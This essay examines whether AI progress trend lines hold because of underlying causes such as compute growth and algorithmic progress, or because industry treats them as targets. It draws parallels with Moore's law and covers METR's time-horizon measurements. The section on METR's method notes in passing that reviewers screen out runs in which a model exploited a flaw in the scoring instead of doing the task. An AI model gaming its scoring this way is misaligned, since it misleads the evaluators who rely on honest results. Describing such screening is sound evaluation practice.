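# Do AI progress trend lines hold because of real dynamics or because industry chases them?

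## AI trend lines and the precedent of Moore's law

Researchers fit AI trend lines to measures of progress in artificial intelligence over time. Several of these measures, including the amount of computation developers use to train their largest models and the length of the tasks that models can complete, have grown at a nearly constant rate for years. Forecasters extend the lines to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level, so the forecasts depend on why the lines have been straight so far. Engineers and historians have debated the same question for decades about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

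### Straight lines on logarithmic graphs

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at $y_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, its value after $t$ months is

$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log_2 y(t) = \log_2 y_0 + \frac{t}{T}.$$

The second equation describes a straight line with slope $1/T$, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. On a logarithmic graph, the step from one minute to two takes up as much space as the step from one hour to two. Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, curves upward on such a graph. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, starts out looking like an exponential and then flattens.

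The scale also makes large errors look small. A tenfold measurement error amounts to only 3.3 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by just under two years if a doubling takes seven months. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to argue that their main forecast would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. They expected that in under a decade, AI agents would handle a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

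The dispute concerns three kinds of trend line. The oldest tracks training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, cited by Kwa and colleagues, estimated that training compute doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Other work that Kwa and colleagues cite found that growth sped up around 2010, at the start of the deep learning era, so the line has not kept one slope.

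Benchmark scores are harder to plot as a long trend line because no model can score above 100 percent. On a single test, models fail almost every question at first, improve quickly and then level off near the maximum, so their scores follow an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three metrics, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on those fields, and computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch saw no comparable speed-up on a further test, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), too little to detect a change in the trend with any confidence.

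The newest of the three kinds of trend line tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes humans. This line has become the most widely discussed, and how its makers construct it affects every later argument about it.

None of these lines is a scaling law, although people often treat the two as one thing. A scaling law is a measured relation between a model's inputs and its prediction error. In its simplest form it reads

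$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The equation contains no date. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, so that ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. If developers double their compute every six months, they get that cut every 20 months. If they double it once a year, they wait 40 months, and if their budgets stop growing they do not get it from compute at all. The same law would produce a different trend line in each case. Better methods can stand in for some of the compute (this is algorithmic progress), but somebody has to find them at a steady pace too. So a line against calendar time needs an explanation of why the inputs kept growing as well as a law that links inputs to results. It also needs some link between prediction error and the thing on the graph,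 since a lower error does not by itself tell anyone how long a task the model can finish.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and used software to score every attempt. Sixty-six are tasks that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to around thirty hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data between two formats, after inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The last seven are research-engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

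METR first times hired professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, receive the same instructions as the AI, and are asked to work fast. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR records two. When it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. The hired experts have no prior context for each task, which makes them much slower. When METR looked at repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. On its web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

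Next, METR connects each model to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and has it try every task several times, typically six to eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to the pattern. In METR's formula, the success rate $p$ on a task of length $t$ is

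$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and it gives less weight to each task that has many near-duplicates in the suite. Solving the formula for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

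$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a model with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.86, the bracket equals 1/4 at 80% reliability. Raising that to the power 1/0.86 gives about 0.2, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in their data. For the example model, the 99% horizon is about 17 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take a great many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

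Finally, METR plots the leading models' $h$ on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and calculates the doubling time from the slope. It chose an exponential curve because linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the data up to March 2025 less well. It rejected a sigmoid because it had seen no slowing yet, and without slowing the data cannot determine the height at which the curve would level off.

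A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and an AI agent usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score.

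### METR's successive doubling times

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 across 13 leading models, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year ($2^{12/7}$). They added that the trend might have sped up in 2024. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, that suggestion rested on just six data points.

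In January 2026 METR released a second version with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, where the first version had 14. Its headline doubling time for the period since 2023 was 131 days, or growth of about 6.9 times a year. Someone who sets this beside the original seven months would conclude that progress had sped up greatly, but the two figures differ in both the period and the tasks. METR published enough detail to separate the two (the yearly growth rates here follow from its doubling times):

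| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

The new tasks did not change the doubling time over the whole period, although METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and had to reuse its old estimates for them. The old suite already showed faster growth in later years. About half of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 comes from starting the line in 2023, and about half from changing the tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line steeper although the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably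 come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The uncertainty is wide for both figures since 2023, at 107 to 161 days for the new one and 129 to 211 for the old one.

These estimates also predate March 2026, when METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The fix lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 percent, which would flatten the line a little.

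*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, gives a November 2026 doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new figure is about 110 days, which looks like a further speed-up compared with the 131 days since 2023 but a slowdown compared with the 89 days since 2024. The headline figures of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months therefore can't be treated as a single series.

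Measurement had become difficult by then because the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. Of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five and had estimated the others. From May 2026, METR warned on its web page that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Outside statisticians have raised further doubts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI is uneven. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that doubling times are much more robust than the horizons.

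### Moore's law

Some observers say that METR's graph now influences the AI industry as Moore's law influenced chipmakers. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, published his forecast in *Electronics* magazine in 1965 and based it on cost. A silicon wafer costs about the same to process however many components it holds, so putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper. But past a certain point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Each year, a particular number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component. From five data points, Moore saw that this number was doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

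That forecast held up well, but in 1975 Moore revised it, saying that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by around 1980. He attributed part of the past growth to designers wasting less of the chip's surface, and he expected a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use up the room that remained. The new memory failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it. Growth slowed immediately, several years earlier than he had predicted, but the two-year doubling time turned out about right. Moore later recalled that he did not think anyone was planning a business around the forecast at the time.

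During the late 1970s and the 1980s, chipmakers settled on a few production methods, and memory chips and microprocessors came to set the pace for the whole industry. Foreign competitors entered the memory market, where buyers cared mainly about price and each new generation of chips held four times as much data as the last. Firms began to schedule production around the rate of improvement they expected from Moore's law. The industry eventually wrote that rate into a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set targets for almost every part of the manufacturing process.

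Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer whom Moore credited with naming the law, said in 1992 that the trend did not feel like a law of physics to people living through it. He said it had to do with human activity and what people allow themselves to believe. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind the trend.

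Historians and other writers have disagreed about how far to take this. *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody, reviewed the debate in IEEE Spectrum for the law's fiftieth anniversary. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, because the leading firms in effect legislated it when they needed a way to coordinate. Making a chip takes many steps, and a change to one step forces changes in the steps before and after it. Separate companies supply the tools and materials for those steps, and they must start work years before the chip exists, without fully knowing one another's plans. A public target lets them all aim for the same date.

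Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, thinks the materials of microelectronics set the pace of Moore's law, and that people could have done little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. If he is right, chips would have improved about as fast even if the industry had believed in a different rate. Brock's view implies instead that a different agreed target would have produced a different trend, within the limits of what engineers could build.

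Mody's view is closer to Brock's, though he grants that materials limit how fast anyone can learn to make things smaller. He compares Moore's law to the law of supply and demand, which people create through their behaviour but experience as a fact. Chief executives felt bound to the schedule because they believed their competitors and suppliers did too. Christophe Lécuyer has studied how Fairchild and Intel used the law. IEEE Spectrum recounts that both firms cut back on their own basic research and kept their scientists close to the factory floor, and that the industry copied them and came to depend on long-range research done elsewhere. That dependence made a common timetable more valuable.

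The dates are evidence against a pure version of Brock's account. Components per chip doubled yearly before anyone could have been aiming at Moore's forecast, and the pace slowed in the 1970s, when, as Moore recalled, nobody was paying the forecast much attention, so a target cannot have caused either the early doubling or the slowdown. A target may better explain why the pace then stayed steady from the late 1970s into the 1990s, but the industry had also standardised its products and methods by then, which alone would have made progress more regular.

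It is also unclear how straight the line was to begin with. People have stated Moore's law with doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months. Over ten years those give growth of about 1,000 times, 100 times and 32 times, so a law that allows all three is hard to disprove. Memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s doubled in density about every 26 months, and the industry attached Moore's name to that rate after the fact. The quantity on the graph also changed, from the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each, to the density of memory chips, and then to the speed of processors. Moore's famous early graph was smooth partly because he left out chips from 1965 to 1968. He wanted to show the limit of what factories could make, and none of those chips came close to it. Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without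 that explanation, and readers took it for a record of chips in general.

Each of these positions has a counterpart in the debate about AI. One explanation is that the trend lines stay straight because compute, money and research effort grow steadily and models learn in regular ways. Another is that companies and investors treat the lines as targets, and meet them because they expect everyone else to. A third is that the lines look straight partly because of the tasks, models, dates and curves that researchers choose when measuring progress.

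## The argument that underlying causes keep the lines straight

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers a common objection to AI forecasts, that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. He agrees that growth has to flatten some day but sees no reason to assume it will do so now. Official forecasters wrongly predicted year after year that growth in solar power would level off, and United Nations demographers repeatedly and wrongly expected falling birth rates to steady. A sigmoid that researchers fitted to METR's graph in early 2026 failed as soon as the next model came out.

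Alexander advises modelling whatever produces the trend, if possible. An epidemiologist can forecast the end of an epidemic from how fast the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it. An engineer could have worked out that ramjet aircraft would reach a maximum speed of about 3,500 km/h. AI forecasters know what data centres cost, but they don't know why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. When people know nothing about the process, Alexander says, they should fall back on Lindy's law and expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has.

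### Lindy's law and the choice of start date

Lindy's law follows from assuming that there is nothing special about the present moment. Suppose a trend has lasted $a$ years, and an observer comes across it at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, $u$, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and its total life is $a/u$. The trend ends within the next $s$ years if $a/u$ is less than $a + s$, which has probability

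$$P = 1 - \frac{a}{a+s}.$$

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so $a$ is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22 percent. The chance reaches one half after seven years, so seven years is the median remaining time. Alexander also calls it the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

He admits that the 2019 start is somewhat arbitrary, and the answer depends heavily on it:

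| Start of the trend | Years elapsed by May 2026 (also the median time remaining) | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, when growth in training compute sped up | 16 | 11% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score sped up | 2 | 50% |

Alexander's wording best supports the last row, since he counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to April 2024, and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. On that count, the trend has an even chance of changing shape again by mid-2028. That change could be another acceleration, as in 2024, so the estimate doesn't support predictions of a slowdown.

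The assumption of ignorance is harder to defend. Lindy's law suits durations with no natural limit, such as how long a book stays in print. A trend that consumes more electricity and chips every year has limits that people can estimate. Observers also don't come across trends at random, since few people draw graphs of trends that ended quickly.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner told readers to trust the trendlines. He broke AI progress into three parts and measured them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so he could add them. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic progress was adding about another half. Together they increased "effective compute" about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. The third part was "unhobbling",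 meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it work through a problem in steps. He concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Aschenbrenner's two measurable rates have held up. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) cites an analysis by John Crox that uses Epoch AI's data and projections. Crox puts compute growth at 3.6 times a year and algorithmic improvement at 3.0 times a year, for a combined 10.7 times, or 1.03 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner had drawn on earlier Epoch AI estimates, so the match mostly means that growth continued.

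Unhobbling is harder to judge. The reasoning models that arrived in late 2024 and the coding agents that followed fit Aschenbrenner's description, but unhobbling has no unit of measurement, so almost any improvement can be counted as an example afterwards. His inference from effective compute to the ability to do a particular job is also loose. It rests partly on likening GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and a scaling law for prediction error can't confirm those comparisons.

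Alexander recommended the essays to a reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, who objected that this was just tracing a trendline, a method with a shaky record. Alexander thought the record was good, citing Moore's law, American GDP and solar power. He added that if progress is equally likely to run slower than the trend, on it or faster, there is a 66 percent chance of artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI at least as smart as humans, within five to ten years. Another reader replied that the forecast's whole basis might be wrong, which could add decades to the timeline. An even three-way split gives that possibility little weight, though Alexander offered the split only as a naive starting point.

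Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Alexander's February post examines, shows the risk of modelling causes instead of extending trend lines. Cotra estimated how much compute AGI would need and when developers would have it, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. She came close on spending and on the price of compute, but she expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over ten years those rates give gains of 14-fold and 59,000-fold. Her main source had measured how quickly researchers reduced the compute needed to match an old image classifier, and progress is much slower on easy tasks like that than at the frontier. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, the date moved to 2030.

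Leaders of AI companies also describe scaling as a regularity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. As with any scaling law, the pace of progress then depends on how fast funders increase those resources. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that scaling up training gives smoothly better results across a range of cognitive tasks. He guessed that algorithmic progress contributed about a factor of four a year.

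Both men run companies that need investors to believe this, so data from inside the companies are better evidence than their statements. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is a model's error at predicting text before developers train it further on tasks such as coding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss falls over time at both companies, and Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curves leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to that stage.

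### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what the argument implies if compute stops growing so fast. They start by assuming that the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of the algorithms $A$:

$$Y = F(AC).$$

They then borrow a standard equation from the economics of research, in which algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, $E$, and ideas may become harder to find as $A$ grows:

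$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

If $E$ grows at a constant rate, the growth of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that companies split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that both grow at the same rate $g$. Writing $\gamma$ for the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more training compute, they get

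$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

Compute therefore contributes both through the training run and through the experiments that improve the algorithms. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda/\beta$ stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a 7-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Starting from six hours, the horizon after five years would be about 2,300 hours (more than a year of full-time work) with 7-month doublings, but about 117 hours (three weeks of full-time work) with 14-month doublings.

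Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would have without the slowdown. Alexander wrote that a collapse in investment would probably delay AI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy its rivals' data centres and carry on. A reader replied that nobody would then build new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop rising. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the doubling time would then steadily lengthen and the delay would keep growing.

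Two straight lines are weak evidence for the equations, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have a constant ratio between their growth rates, even if neither causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the amount of compute differs. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. One common slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95 percent after they corrected for how efficiently each developer had split its compute between model size and data.

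They don't regard this as decisive, because they had only two model families and estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

The model's biggest assumption is that only compute limits research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour matters too, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so a 7-month doubling time becomes just under 13 months. But it counts only human staff. If AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year while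 compute grew fourfold, the time horizon would, by the same formula, grow about 55 percent faster than with human hiring alone.

### How fast compute is growing, and its limits

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year. That is somewhat above the factor of 3.6 in Crox's analysis, which also includes companies' plans for the next few years. Crox attributes the growth to companies' willingness to spend, the falling price of computation, and longer training runs. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because companies eventually have to release their models. Chips are getting cheaper, partly through Moore's law, but most of the remaining growth depends on spending, and therefore on whether investors keep paying.

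Physical limits looked some way off when Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined them in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). They estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

- The power supply would allow about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations.
- Chip production would allow about $9 \times 10^{29}$.
- The supply of training data would allow about $2 \times 10^{30}$.
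- Latency would allow about $3 \times 10^{31}$. A model has to process each batch of data layer by layer, and signals between chips take time, so extra chips eventually stop making a run faster.

Power is the tightest of these limits, and even it would allow a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. A developer that used $10^{26}$ operations in 2026 and quadrupled that amount every year would not reach that size until 2032. But Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, also writing for Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that growth would slow sooner because bigger computing projects have longer lead times.

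Anthropic's figures from December 2026 complicate this picture. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under $10^{26}$ operations. GPT-3 used roughly $10^{23}$ in 2020. Growth of 3.6 times a year from there would reach about $2 \times 10^{26}$ by 2026, and growth of 4.5 times a year would reach about $8 \times 10^{26}$. So most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the compute trend.

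"Most" leaves room for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes training after pretraining, but a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. A company can also buy far more compute without spending it on final training runs. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits Whitfill and colleagues' view that experiments drive improvements in algorithms, but fits less well with their numbers, in which algorithms and training compute contribute about equally to the growth of the time horizon.

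How fast algorithms improve is itself uncertain. The usual estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds higher but broadly consistent rates. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025, but it measures the fall in compute needed to match a level of ability that others have already reached. Copying a known result is easier than producing a new one, so this estimate doesn't show that the frontier moved that fast.

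Some algorithmic progress may depend on compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one in 2017 and 2018. Its advantage grows as developers scale up. If many improvements work like this, better algorithms couldn't fully make up for a slowdown in compute, because some of them help only in bigger models.

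### AI's own contribution to research

Steady causes produce a straight line, but AI now does part of the research that improves AI, which could bend the line upward. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

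The published estimate rests on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that judgment, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

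Doubling overall progress would require a much larger boost to research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's figure. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two and a half to three times as fast to double the total. Experiments need compute as well as people, and if the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be roughly the square of the boost to algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates a labour boost of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent.

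*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that METR's finding of a twofold speed-up from extra labour, with no acceleration in compute, rules out the strictest versions of the view that compute is the only limit. Davidson still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later, which he has always found more plausible.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

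The timing gives this some support. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The acceleration had begun months before February. AI can speed up researchers without leading their projects, but METR itself thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, which suggests that any speed-up at Anthropic had not happened at every lab.

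If Anthropic's line steepened because the company was catching up on reinforcement learning, it should stay straight at the new slope. If AI labour is now the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless compute runs short or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gain.

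## The argument that the industry chases the lines

People who say the AI industry chases its trend lines make two claims. One is that the lines are self-fulfilling forecasts. Investors and companies see a line, expect it to continue, and pay for the chips and researchers that keep it going, so the progress is real but the forecast is one of its causes. The other claim rests on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. If companies train models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, scores will rise faster than general usefulness.

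Both claims could be true, but a self-fulfilling line would bend if people stopped believing in it, while an inflated line could stay straight for years even as AI improved more slowly at everything the line doesn't measure.

### METR's graph as a self-fulfilling forecast

In July 2026, an evaluator who had designed one of METR's tasks argued that the time-horizon graph both predicts and causes growth in AI capabilities. The main example was a January 2026 article by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia. They wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. They cited METR's seven-month doubling time and used it to project that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The evaluator thought the graph had probably brought more money into AI, because venture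 capitalists tend to copy one another. If this argument is right, the graph can cause growth even if companies don't train on METR's tasks or aim for a high score, as long as investors treat it as a reason to fund them.

The graph is influential. Witkin calls it a bellwether of AI progress in *Against the METR graph*, although he thinks its design is too weak for that role. But a citation doesn't show that an investment would have gone elsewhere without the graph. Sequoia already owned stakes in AI companies, so it had a reason to publicise any graph that made them look promising.

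Critics of the self-fulfilling account argue that METR's graph came too late to have caused the trend. METR published it in March 2025, after every model on it had come out, so it can't have caused the six years of growth it recorded or the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to October 2024. But belief in trend lines is older than METR's graph. Amodei and Hernandez published their line for training compute in 2018, and a general faith in scaling could have attracted money long before anyone measured a time horizon.

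The critics add, correctly, that the relation between compute and error doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and in this respect scaling laws are more like physics than like Moore's law. But companies choose how fast to buy compute, based on what they expect to get for it.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, described what we would see if METR's time-horizon graph were mainly driving investment. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better at acting independently, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and company roadmaps would set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher saw none of this and thought time horizons were much harder to plan around than the next generation of chips. An employee of a leading AI company said the company had its own reasons to care about long tasks, unrelated to METR's benchmark. To avoid encouraging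 a race, METR publishes no leaderboard, keeps many tasks private and doesn't colour the models on its graph by company.

OpenAI has published something close to a roadmap, though. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that the company met the goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both targets have dates, and the first is partly a target for task length. But OpenAI itself defined the intern and measured whether it had met the goal, and one company's goal doesn't coordinate an industry the way the chipmakers' shared roadmap did.

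### Whether the published pace has held

The doubling time on METR's graph has fallen from about seven months to about 3.6, and only part of the drop comes from changes to METR's tasks. If the graph worked as a target, progress should have stayed near the published rate, because companies that fell behind would spend more to catch up and companies that were ahead would have less reason to hurry.

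In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that relied on the published rate. In January 2026 the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, although the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly twice what the old rate implied, although METR had changed its tasks again.

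The 2018 compute line missed in the other direction. Amodei and Hernandez had found that compute grew more than elevenfold a year, while Epoch AI later estimated four- to fivefold. The estimates cover different models and periods, so some of the apparent slowdown may come from the method. Still, publishing these rates does not seem to have made the industry keep to them.

This is stronger evidence against a target than against belief in general. A target would keep the pace steady, but optimism can reinforce itself because good results attract money, which buys compute, which produces better results. That would make the line steeper, as has happened, but so would other causes. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which could expand quickly because it started from a small share of companies' compute. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026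 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

### How long investors can keep paying

Belief matters most for spending. Suppose the computation a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year and training runs get no longer. To keep training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, as in Crox's analysis, a company would have to raise its spending 2.4-fold a year, or about 80-fold over five years. Few companies could pay for that out of current income, so investors have to expect far more income later.

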